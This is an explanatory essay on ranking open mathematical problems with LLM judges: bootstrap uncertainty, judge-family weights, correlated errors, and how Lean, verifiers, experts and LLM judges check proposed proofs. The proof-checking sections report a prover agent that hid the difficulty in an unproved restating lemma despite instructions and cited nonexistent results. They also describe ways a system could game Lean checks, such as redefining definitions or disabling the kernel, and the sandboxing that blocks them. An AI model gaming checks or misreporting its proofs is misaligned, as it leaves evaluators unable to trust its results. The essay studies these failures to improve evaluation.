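Even with one algorithm and a large dataset, first place can depend on very few comparisons. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of comparisons whose removal would change the leader. They estimated how much each comparison affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones, and refitted the Bradley–Terry scores to confirm that the order had changed.

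| Data | Judges | Removals that changed first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 |
| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 9 of 49,938 |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 |
| MT-bench | Language models | 40 of 2,400 |
| MT-bench | People with expertise | 92 of 3,355 |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Upsets like these have a large effect because the fit depends on the difference between the expected and actual results. Losing to an opponent that a model is expected to beat 95% of the time counts almost twice as much against it as losing to an equally strong one.

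This is a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. The result mostly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. It doesn't make the whole ranking worthless, but a headline that names the most important open problem, or the best model, may still depend on two unusual verdicts. Huang and colleagues found no consistent difference in fragility between human judges and language models. They suspect that MT-bench was less fragile because it used 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also compared only six models.

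### What ProofAtlas' 1,000 fits measure

ProofAtlas estimates the uncertainty in its ranks with a method called the bootstrap. It draws a new dataset at random from the original comparisons, with replacement, so some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the scores and records every problem's rank, repeating the process for a total of 1,000 fits. To get a 95% range for one problem, one could sort its 1,000 ranks and discard the 25 highest and the 25 lowest. If the remaining ranks run from 140 to 230, a published rank of 180 is much less exact than it looks.

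The site calls these "grouped-pair" fits, which presumably means that all the verdicts on a pair stay together when the program draws a new dataset. This is sensible because if four models judged the same pair in both orders, the eight verdicts would share the same two descriptions and perhaps the same mistake. Drawing them separately would treat them as independent evidence and make the ranges too narrow. Each new dataset leaves out about 37% of the compared pairs on average, so a problem whose position depends on a few pairs should have a wide range.

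The bootstrap can measure this kind of noise because it varies from one comparison to another. It can't detect a bias that every judge shares, because the same bias is in every new dataset. Suppose two problems are equally important, but every judge's bias toward fame adds 0.5 to the score of one of them. The famous problem will win about 62% of comparisons between the two.

| Comparisons of the pair | Typical estimate of the gap | 95% range | True gap |
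|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | −0.3 to 1.3 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0 |

The range is wide enough to include the true answer with 25 comparisons but too narrow with 2,500, so collecting more data has made the wrong answer look more certain. ProofAtlas carefully describes its ranges as uncertainty in the comparisons. They don't cover the choice of criterion, the wording of the problems, or the weights the site gives to different model families.

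Bootstrap intervals also depend on the pool and the opponents used. Daynauth and colleagues cite a Chatbot Arena interval of only about two points either way, and warn that it is little guide to how a model would do against opponents it hadn't faced. Huang and colleagues found that removing a few well-chosen votes could also change rankings based on bootstrap intervals.

### Better ways to report a ranking

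The easiest improvement is to print the rank range beside the rank. ProofAtlas includes available ranges and comparison counts in its expanded entries, but a reader who only scans the list sees 500 exact positions. A ranking could also group problems that the data can't separate. Santi and Friel (2025), in *The Bradley-Terry Stochastic Block Model*, extend the model to sort items into clusters and give all items in a cluster the same rank. A list of perhaps ten tiers would be less exciting than a top 500, but easier to defend. For a particular pair of problems, the share of bootstrap fits that rank one above the other is more informative than the difference between their ranks.

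An evaluator should also report how many cycles the judges produced and how many would be expected from noise alone. Cycles are hard to detect in sparse data because a group of three problems can reveal one only if judges compared all three pairs. The 1,273 problems form about 343 million groups of three, but if judges compared a random 5% of all pairs, only about 43,000 groups, or one in 8,000, would have all three comparisons. It would be worth choosing some groups deliberately and having judges compare each pair in them many times.

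Held-out comparisons are a broader test of the single scale. The evaluator sets aside all the verdicts on some pairs, so that none of them influence the fit, then fits the model to the rest and checks its predictions. Problems given a 70% chance of winning should win about 70% of the time. In the example of the cycle, a model fitted only to A against B and B against C would give A an 84% chance of beating C, but the judges chose A only 40% of the time, so the model would fail the test. A model that passes predicts the judges well, but the judges could still be wrong about importance.

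Finally, the evaluator can refit the ranking to the same verdicts under other assumptions, such as a different algorithm, a weaker penalty on extreme scores, or a pool without near-duplicates. This takes very little computation because it needs no new calls to a language model. If a problem ranks 40th in the published fit but anywhere from 25th to 120th in the others, readers should see that wider range too, because resampling under one set of assumptions would have missed it. ProofAtlas describes its bootstrap and family check, but its explanation doesn't mention counting cycles or testing on held-out pairs.

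## Weighting judges from different model families

ProofAtlas combines verdicts from four model families. Models in a family come from one developer or line and tend to share training data and errors. OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude each have a weight of 1.00, Z.ai's GLM has 0.95, and DeepSeek has 0.90. ProofAtlas describes these weights as "modeling choices, not measured probabilities of correctness". It doesn't explain the choice of numbers or give the formula that uses them.

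### What a weight does in the fit

Here is one simple way to use such weights, as an illustration, since ProofAtlas may do something else. Finding the Bradley–Terry scores that make the verdicts most probable is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities. To weight the judges, a program multiplies each logarithm by the family's weight, *w*:

Total = sum of *w* × log P(verdict)

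A DeepSeek verdict then counts nine tenths as much as an OpenAI verdict. Suppose an OpenAI model compares problems A and B ten times and chooses A 70% of the time, while a DeepSeek model chooses A 40% of the time.

| Weights and comparisons | Weighted wins for A | Weighted total | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, 10 comparisons each | 7 + 4 = 11 | 20 | 55.0% |
| 1.00 and 0.90, 10 comparisons each | 7 + 3.6 = 10.6 | 19 | 55.8% |
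| 1.00 and 0.90, but 30 from DeepSeek | 7 + 10.8 = 17.8 | 37 | 48.1% |

The weights move A's share by less than one percentage point. Tripling DeepSeek's comparisons moves it by almost eight points and puts B ahead, although both models have the same preferences as before. DeepSeek now supplies 73% of the total weight, and the weight on each of its comparisons would have to fall to 0.30 to cancel the effect of the extra ones.

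*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) writes the likelihood as a sum weighted by the number of comparisons. A family's published weight therefore tells us little about its influence unless we also know how many comparisons it supplied. ProofAtlas' explanation of its method doesn't state how many comparisons each family supplied.

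If each family judged every pair of problems exactly once, the weights could only break ties, because any three families outweigh the fourth. If OpenAI and Claude chose one problem and GLM and DeepSeek chose the other, the first problem would win by 2.00 to 1.85, and the weights would raise its share from 50% to 51.9%.

### What the weights would mean for independent judges

Suppose one problem in each pair really is more important, each judge has a known probability *p* of picking it, and the judges make their mistakes independently. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that the best rule is then a weighted vote, as *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts. Each judge's weight is the log-odds of being right, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

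The logarithm is there because evidence from independent judges multiplies. A vote for A from a judge with 80% accuracy multiplies the odds that A is more important by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A vote from a judge with 65% accuracy multiplies them by only 1.86. Two such judges voting for B multiply the odds for B by about 3.4, so the better judge outweighs them.

*Towards Group Learning* (2022) notes that multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which side wins, so only the ratios between weights matter. The log-odds for 80% accuracy are 1.386. Nine tenths of that is 1.248, which corresponds to 77.7% accuracy.

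| Accuracy of a judge with weight 1.00 | Accuracy implied by 0.95 | Accuracy implied by 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59.5% | 59.0% |
| 80% | 78.9% | 77.7% |
| 95% | 94.3% | 93.4% |

On this reading, ProofAtlas' weights imply that the four families are almost equally reliable. If OpenAI's models were right 80% of the time and DeepSeek's 70%, DeepSeek's weight should be 0.61. This conversion from accuracy to weight is only approximate, because in a Bradley–Terry fit a judge's accuracy also depends on how far apart the two problems are.

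The implied differences are also too small to measure in practice. An evaluator would need to test each judge on about 2,500 comparisons with known answers to separate 80% accuracy from 77.7% by two standard errors. No such answers exist for the importance of open problems. ProofAtlas rightly calls the weights choices, but readers who see two decimal places may still assume the weights were measured.

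### How shared errors reduce the number of judges

Judges trained on much the same text often make the same mistakes, so the independent-judge formula overstates how much evidence their agreement provides. To measure the overlap in their errors, researchers give judges questions with known answers and record a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct answer. The correlation between two judges' records, *r*, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same questions.

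Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4%. If the correlation *r* between their errors is 0.6, both are wrong on 13.6%, so when one judge is wrong, the other is wrong 68% of the time.

Averaging over more judges reduces random error, but it does so more slowly if the errors are correlated. The variance of the average of *n* equally reliable judges is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times the variance of one judge. For *m* independent judges it would be 1/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

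*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Four judges with an average correlation of 0.6 are therefore worth 4/2.8, or about 1.4 independent ones.

| Number of judges | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

However many judges an evaluator adds, the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*.

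The families' weights also shouldn't be set separately, because their mistakes can be correlated. If OpenAI's models and Claude always made the same mistakes, the second family would add no information, so the two together should count as one judge. ProofAtlas' weights would give them a combined 52% of the total if all four families supplied the same number of comparisons.

### How often different developers' models make the same mistake

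Nobody can measure *r* for judgements of importance, because that would require knowing which judgements were wrong. The available experiments use tasks with answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% from guessing. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had publicly described any connection between them.

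Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability a model gives to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

They also found that judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for how accurate those models were. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher when the same questions were graded against an answer key. Models didn't write the open problems, so this bias may matter less when judges rank them by importance. It could still matter if a model from one family wrote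 the descriptions that all the judges read.

These overlap figures don't translate directly into *r*, because a comparison of two problems has only one wrong answer. Two newer studies measured *r* directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

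The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% for simulated judges that had the same error rates but made their mistakes independently. The best single model scored 71.8%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Some of these apparent errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences that most of the 100 people read differently. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

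In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers, a task closer to ranking problems. They tested ten judges, made by running each of five small open-weight models with two prompts, and three much stronger models from different companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Study | Judges | Task | Average *r* | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
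| Hossain and colleagues | 10, from small open-weight models | Choosing the better answer | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | 9, from seven families | Relating two sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | The same 9 | Choosing the better answer | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three strong models were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Part of this may come from mistakes in the reference answers. If an answer key is wrong on 2% of questions, perfect judges will all be marked wrong on that 2%, and the fewer real errors judges make, the more these cases contribute to the correlation. The study doesn't identify the cause, though the correlation was just as high on a second dataset on safety, where the same models averaged only 71% accuracy.

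Judges can be accurate even when their effective number is low. Hossain and colleagues combined 11 weak and strong judges into a panel worth 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right slightly less often (91.5%) than that of the three strong models (93.3%).

Using judges from different developers seems to reduce their correlation only a little. In Kohli's study, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair, Claude and Gemini (0.60), came from different families. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models were (0.40). Family weights treat each family as a separate source of evidence, so they may miss most of the dependence between judges.

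None of these studies covered the importance of mathematical problems. We guess that the correlation there is at least as high, because every family learned which problems are famous from largely the same papers, surveys and encyclopedia articles. If *r* is between 0.4 and 0.6, ProofAtlas' four families are equivalent to 1.4 to 1.8 independent judges.

Shared errors also make ordinary significance tests find significant differences too often. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 questions and tested whether the ten small-model judges significantly preferred the reference answers. The result was significant in 79% of samples when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they counted each question once. ProofAtlas' grouped-pair bootstrap presumably avoids this mistake.

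### Estimating reliability without an answer key

An evaluator can estimate the weights from the judges' verdicts instead of choosing them by hand. The oldest well-known method is Dawid–Skene, published in 1979. A program starts with the majority's answer to each question and scores every judge against those answers. It then works out the answers again, giving more weight to the judges who scored well, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

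Giving less weight to judges that often disagree with the rest works if the judges' errors are independent, because such judges are then probably inaccurate. It can fail badly if most of the judges share a bias. Suppose four judges compare 100 pairs of problems, and in 60 pairs the more famous problem is also the more important one. Three judges always choose the more famous problem, and the fourth always chooses the more important one.

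| Judge | Truly correct | Agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three that follow fame | 60% | 100% |
| The fourth | 100% | 60% |

The program would receive only the last column. It would rate the three biased judges as almost perfect and give the only accurate judge the lowest weight, and repeating the steps would reinforce the error. Equal weights would produce the same wrong answers here, but they wouldn't make the fourth judge appear unreliable.

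In Kohli's experiment, Dawid–Skene was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On another dataset, it did slightly better than the majority, closing about a tenth of the gap to independent judges. Even weighting the judges by their true accuracy raised the score on the first dataset only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weighting helps little when judges make the same mistakes.

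Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, adapts the idea to comparisons. It gives each judge a reliability *η* between 0 and 1 and fits it together with the scores:

P(judge prefers *i*) = *η* × P(*i* beats *j*) + (1 − *η*) × P(*j* beats *i*)

A judge with *η* = 1 follows the shared scores, one with *η* = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with *η* near 0 tends to reverse the order. This parameter suits crowds of paid workers, some of whom click at random or sabotage the task. Xu, Tan and colleagues argue that it suits language models less well, since they rarely behave like saboteurs but vary in how well they notice small differences.

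Their own model gives each judge a slope, *γ*, that multiplies the difference in scores:

P(judge prefers *i*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*γ*(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ))

In one group of eight judges, the slopes ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. When two items' scores differ by 1, the judge with the steepest slope would choose the higher-scoring one 97% of the time, and the judge with the flattest slope would choose it 51% of the time. A judge with a nearly flat slope hardly affects the ranking.

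Fitting a slope for each judge can improve a ranking when some judges are much noisier than others. On Chatbot Arena data, it raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. In another test with six weak judges and two strong ones, it raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. The second result is weaker evidence because the reference came from fitting the same type of model to all the data.

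Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, tested a similar model on summaries that people had graded. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.505 with the human grades, slightly above the 0.494 without slopes and the 0.484 for Crowd-BT. The model generally gave the most influence to the judges with the fewest cycles in their choices.

A slope therefore depends on more than how often a judge votes with the majority, and a very consistent judge in the minority can gain influence. But the shared scores still come mainly from what most judges prefer. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without ground truth, no such method can tell a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority. Xu, Tan and colleagues warn that a slope measures how strongly a judge responds to the fitted ranking, not whether that ranking is right. Their model also assumes that errors are independent,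 given the scores and slopes.

### Aligning scales is different from making judges accurate

ProofAtlas says that its model includes "calibration across model families". Calibration usually means that events given, say, a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The site mentions no outcomes to compare with, so the phrase probably means putting the families' judgments on a common scale.

Judges can agree on the order of problems but express it with different strength, so their scales need aligning. Suppose one family gives Goldbach's conjecture a 90% chance of beating the Hadwiger–Nelson problem and another gives it 75%. The difference may reflect only how decisively each family tends to answer. A standard adjustment called temperature scaling divides a judge's log-odds by a number *T*. With *T* = 2, the first family's odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, or 75%, which matches the second family's estimate.

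The same adjustment would reduce a 90% preference for the wrong problem to 75%. Rescaling one judge's probabilities never changes which problem it favours in a comparison, but it can change the combined ranking by giving that judge less weight. Slopes have much the same effect without needing labels, whereas Qian and colleagues needed human grades to choose *T*. They also found that slopes gave better overall rankings than temperature scaling on both of their main datasets.

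Once the scales match, the families' probabilities will look more alike. The adjustment causes this, so it shouldn't count as new evidence that the families agree.

### Which weights to use

Equal weights are a sensible default because they are easy to explain and nobody can suspect the evaluator of adjusting them to get a preferred ranking. ProofAtlas' weights are nearly equal. For the weights to be equal in practice, though, each family has to supply the same number of comparisons, or the program has to divide each family's weight by its number of comparisons. Equal weights are a poor choice if one judge is close to random, which is when estimated slopes help most. An evaluator using four current, capable families is more likely to have judges that share a bias than one that is close to random, and estimated weights don't fix shared bias.

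Of these options, only checking the judges against expert comparisons adds outside evidence. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set, and their methods need about 100 labelled examples. That is enough to identify a bad judge but far too few to justify a weight of 0.90. If a judge got 80 of 100 comparisons right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%, so its log-odds weight could be anywhere from about two thirds to nearly one and a half times the value for 80%.

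The choice of comparisons matters as much as their number. If the experts compared only famous problems with obscure, minor ones, a judge that simply ranked problems by fame would score very well. The set should therefore include little-known problems with large consequences. The experts' answers are also opinions, so validating the weights against them would only bring the ranking closer to those experts' views.

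The remaining option is to publish a separate ranking for each family. A combined ranking can hide disagreement between judges, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*. Their example compares code that is correct but terse with code that is polished but has a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers the correct code 62% of the time, while two general-purpose judges each prefer it only 15% of the time. Pooling the three judges gives the correct code a 31% chance of winning, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't correct that.

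The expert would need nearly six times the weight of each generalist to reverse that result, so a difference like that between 0.90 and 1.00 would be far too small. Positive slopes can't represent the disagreement either, because they change how strongly each judge follows the shared order but not the order itself. Yu and colleagues' model estimates a consensus ranking and each judge's systematic departures from it, with confidence intervals for both.

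Separate rankings for each family are noisier than a combined one. If the four families supplied equally many comparisons, each ranking would rest on a quarter of the data and have standard errors about twice as large, so small differences between families would mean little. But readers should know if OpenAI's models and Claude ranked a problem around 40th while the other two families ranked it around 300th, and a single combined rank hides this. ProofAtlas' explanation describes only a combined ranking.

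An evaluator who wants to publish one list can at least leave out each family in turn and refit the scores. When Kohli removed judges one at a time, six of the nine removals made the majority vote more accurate. Judgments of importance can't be checked for accuracy, but if a problem leaves the top 500 whenever one family is missing, its place on the list depends on that family's judgments.

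## Checking a proposed solution

A proposed solution is either right or wrong, although judges can disagree indefinitely about which problem matters more. Evaluators check solutions with Lean, verifiers, expert reviewers or LLM judges. Any of these can accept a wrong solution (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection).

### Checking a proof in Lean

A check in Lean starts with a statement that the evaluator trusts and a proof that nobody needs to trust. FrontierMath Erdős gives both to Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom run it in a separate container with no network access, so an AI system gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean. Comparator works in four steps:

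1. It compiles the statement and the submission in a sandbox, because Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles.
2. It compares the submitted theorem with the trusted statement. The two must be identical, and so must every definition they depend on. Otherwise a system could redefine "prime" so that a hard conjecture about primes became trivial.
3. It lists the axioms behind the proof and allows only Lean's three standard ones. A gap marked "sorry" counts as an extra axiom, so it fails here.
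4. It runs the whole proof through the kernel again, in case the submission had switched off the kernel's checks.

These precautions can change results. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, reports that a stricter screening removed 35 previously accepted proofs across nine runs. The screening ruled out a shortcut that lets a proof rely on Lean's compiler for a calculation instead of having the kernel check it. The removed proofs may still be correct, but there are known ways to make the compiler accept a false result.

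The kernel can have bugs too. Xena mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that could let it accept a false theorem. Running a proof through independently written checkers, as people did with the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, makes it much less likely that such a bug will lead to a false proof being accepted.

AI provers make many errors that Lean can catch. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes the DeepMind agent that attempted 353 statements from open Erdős problems. In failed attempts, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, even after the team told it not to. It also relied on supposedly established results that did not exist. Lean rejects a proof with either flaw, while a reader could miss both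 in a long prose proof.

### When the Lean statement means something else

The main remaining risk is that the trusted statement doesn't express the intended problem. For example, the answer to Erdős Problem 741 depends on what "density" means. Let *A* be a set of whole numbers, and let *A* + *A* be the set of all sums of two members of *A*. If *A* + *A* has positive density, can one always split *A* into two parts, *A*₁ and *A*₂, so that *A*₁ + *A*₁ and *A*₂ + *A*₂ both have positive density?

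The density of a set is the share of the numbers from 1 to *N* that belong to it, as *N* grows. For the multiples of 3, this share settles at one third. For the numbers whose first digit is 1, it never settles. It is 56% up to 199, 11% up to 999, and 56% again up to 1,999. Mathematicians can describe a set like this by its upper density, the highest level the share keeps returning to, or its lower density, the lowest such level.

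Adamczewski and Bloom give the status of each reading of the problem:

| Meaning of "positive density" | Can one always split *A*? |
|---|---|
| The share settles at a positive value | No |
| The upper density is positive | Yes |
| The lower density is positive | Open |

The DeepMind agent first disproved the literal reading, which requires the share to converge to a limit. After people amended the wording to "upper density", it proved that version. Both Lean proofs are valid, but checking them in Lean doesn't establish which question Erdős meant to ask.

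The literal "no" is also less interesting than it sounds, because the upper-density result implies that even a counterexample has a split in which both upper densities are positive. That split fails the literal test only because at least one of the shares never converges. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741*, a page of the Formal Conjectures documentation, now lists a separate Lean statement for each reading.

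Experts on Tsoukalas and colleagues' team reviewed the Lean statement after each Erdős solution. Before attempting an OEIS conjecture, the agent also had to prove that the formal definition of the sequence gave the right first few terms. The team reviewed all 44 OEIS conjectures that the agent proved and found no mistranslations, but *OEIS Open*, which reuses all 492 statements, says that some are probably wrong. Reviewing only the solved statements prevents undeserved credit but misses any mistranslation that made a problem impossible to solve.

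A Lean file may also prove less than the paper it comes with. Xena, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), discusses 290 of OpenAI's October theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One example is the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The headline theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees a Lean file beside a paper could easily assume it did.

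However, the release shows what can go wrong without Lean. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired 14 others. According to Xena, the three withdrawn papers contained a sign error and had no Lean code.

Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the prose proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. The paper finds that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the prose proof, so Lean's acceptance doesn't validate the prose proof. It also argues that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation, because resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than any computational problem.

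That matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument, but much less for a benchmark that checks only whether a system proved a given statement. Firsching and colleagues note that OpenAI used the statement already in Formal Conjectures and adapted only details such as imports and notation, so the theorem doesn't depend on the prose. Reviewing the statement before anyone has a proof also stops a solver from choosing a convenient wording.

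### The cost of formalising a correct argument

An evaluator who accepts only Lean proofs can reject a correct argument because the system failed to write it in Lean. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised the main results of two research papers on Erdős problems, which took 258 lemmas and theorems. Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours. An evaluator who relied on Aristotle to translate prose proofs into Lean would have rejected two correct papers.

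The cost of formalising a proof is hard to estimate separately. Tsoukalas and colleagues report a computing cost of a few hundred dollars per Erdős problem, but that covers both finding the argument and writing it in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that if a proof uses standard results missing from Mathlib, recreating them may take more work than the argument itself. For this reason, they think their benchmark may substantially understate mathematical ability.

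Formalising mathematical results seems to be getting easier quickly. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to formalise their own results.

A strict format can also miss valuable work that isn't a full solution. If a system proved that an Erdős conjecture implies the Collatz conjecture, mathematicians might be satisfied with that result for now, since proving the Erdős conjecture would then be at least as hard as proving Collatz, a famous open problem. FrontierMath Erdős would give no credit, because the system would have neither proved nor disproved the Erdős conjecture.

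### Checking an object with a verifier

For some problems, checking an answer is far easier than finding one. An example is the search for a 668-by-668 Hadamard matrix, a grid of 1s and −1s in which multiplying any two rows position by position and adding up the results gives zero. The number of ways to fill the grid has about 134,000 digits, so nobody can try them all. But a program can check a proposed grid by testing all 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about 150 million multiplications, and a laptop can do that in seconds.

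This check tests the definition exactly, so a wrong matrix can pass only if the program has a bug. A numerical match is weaker evidence. HorizonMath accepts a proposed formula for an unknown constant if its value agrees with a high-precision calculation. Suppose a system tries ten billion formulas whose values are spread evenly between 1 and 2. About 100,000 of them will match a given number to five decimal places by chance. At 20 decimal places, the chance of even one accidental match is about one in ten billion.

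Agreement to many digits is strong evidence that two numbers are equal, but no number of matching digits proves it. For example, *e*^(π√163) differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, so a check to 25 significant digits would wrongly treat them as equal.

A system could also write out the known digits and present them as a formula. HorizonMath uses an LLM judge to reject such answers, so even this verifier depends partly on a model's output. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the benchmark's documentation describes accepted formulas as "best regarded as conjectures until proven".

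Verifiers can also reject correct answers. On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems because their verifiers wouldn't have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find a surface with many singularities, points where the surface isn't smooth. Epoch AI had found in June that this problem's verifier couldn't handle one of the methods described in the prompt.

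The other was the benchmark's highest-tier knot problem, which asked for an algorithm. Epoch AI doesn't explain how that verifier was inadequate. In general, a program can test an algorithm on only a limited number of cases in a limited time, so a correct but slow algorithm might fail.

A mathematician has to write a new verifier for every problem, which takes considerable work. Once the verifier exists, checking another system's answer takes almost no effort.

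### Expert review in First Proof's third batch

Experts can check almost any argument, including those too long or awkward to formalise. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) used ten research problems with unpublished human proofs of at most 12 pages, so the reviewers knew each had a reasonably short solution.

The organisers ran five AI systems from 2 to 5 October, giving each 24 hours and no human help. About thirty reviewers graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. They gave separate scores for correctness, exposition (how clearly the solution is written) and attribution (whether it credits the earlier work it uses).

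*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that First Proof scored answers from −1 to 1 and counted an answer as correct if its correctness score averaged at least 0.5. Declining to answer earned zero. First Proof introduced negative scores to encourage systems to decline rather than give a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system gains on average by answering only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

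| System | Models used | Answers submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Five models, including GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra alone | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 10 | 0 |

The number of correct answers doesn't reflect the penalty. MerLean had four correct answers to Siege's three, but six of MerLean's ten answers fell short, compared with two of Siege's five. An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid wrong proofs might prefer Siege.

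ProofCouncil cost $1,888 for the ten problems, while GPT-6 Astra on its own cost $36, so ProofCouncil's two additional correct answers cost about $926 each. Spending more didn't guarantee success, since Humanize cost about $2,000 and every answer it gave contained major errors.

The separate scores also show that a correct proof may not be ready to publish. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for exposition. With only an overall score, a reader couldn't tell whether a low score meant a wrong proof or a badly written one.

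Expert verdicts are still partly subjective. Reviewers can overlook an error or reject a correct argument because they can't follow it. They also have to review a new set of answers for every new system. The five systems submitted 45 answers, and two or three reviewers read each one, for a total of 90 to 135 reports. Another system that answered all ten problems would need 20 to 30 more.

### LLM judges on open problems

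In OpenProblemBench, Li and colleagues replace the reviewers with four models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Each judge sees the exact problem statement and one submission. It first lists what a solution must establish, then examines the assumptions, the decisive steps of the proof and any supporting calculations. It may redo calculations, but it must not fill in a missing lemma or use another judge's conclusion.

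Each judge marks the problem as solved, partially solved or unsolved. It also rates partial progress as trivial, nontrivial or a breakthrough, and it can mark a review incomplete if it lacks the evidence to decide. All four judges reviewed each of the 574 submissions from seven models, producing 2,296 reviews.

There are no reference solutions, so the most direct test of the judges is whether they agree, and they often didn't. All four judges were also among the seven models being judged. The table below, calculated from the published solve rates, groups the "solved" verdicts on submissions by which model wrote them.

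| Judge | Verdicts of "solved" on 164 submissions from OpenAI's models | Verdicts of "solved" on 410 submissions from other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 19 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14 | 22 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most generous judge of OpenAI's submissions and by far the strictest of the rest. It may favour solutions that resemble its own, as judges did in earlier experiments. Or it may be better than the other judges at finding errors, and the other developers' models may have made more of them. Only a check by experts or in Lean could show which explanation is right, and the answer would affect estimates of how far ahead OpenAI's models are.

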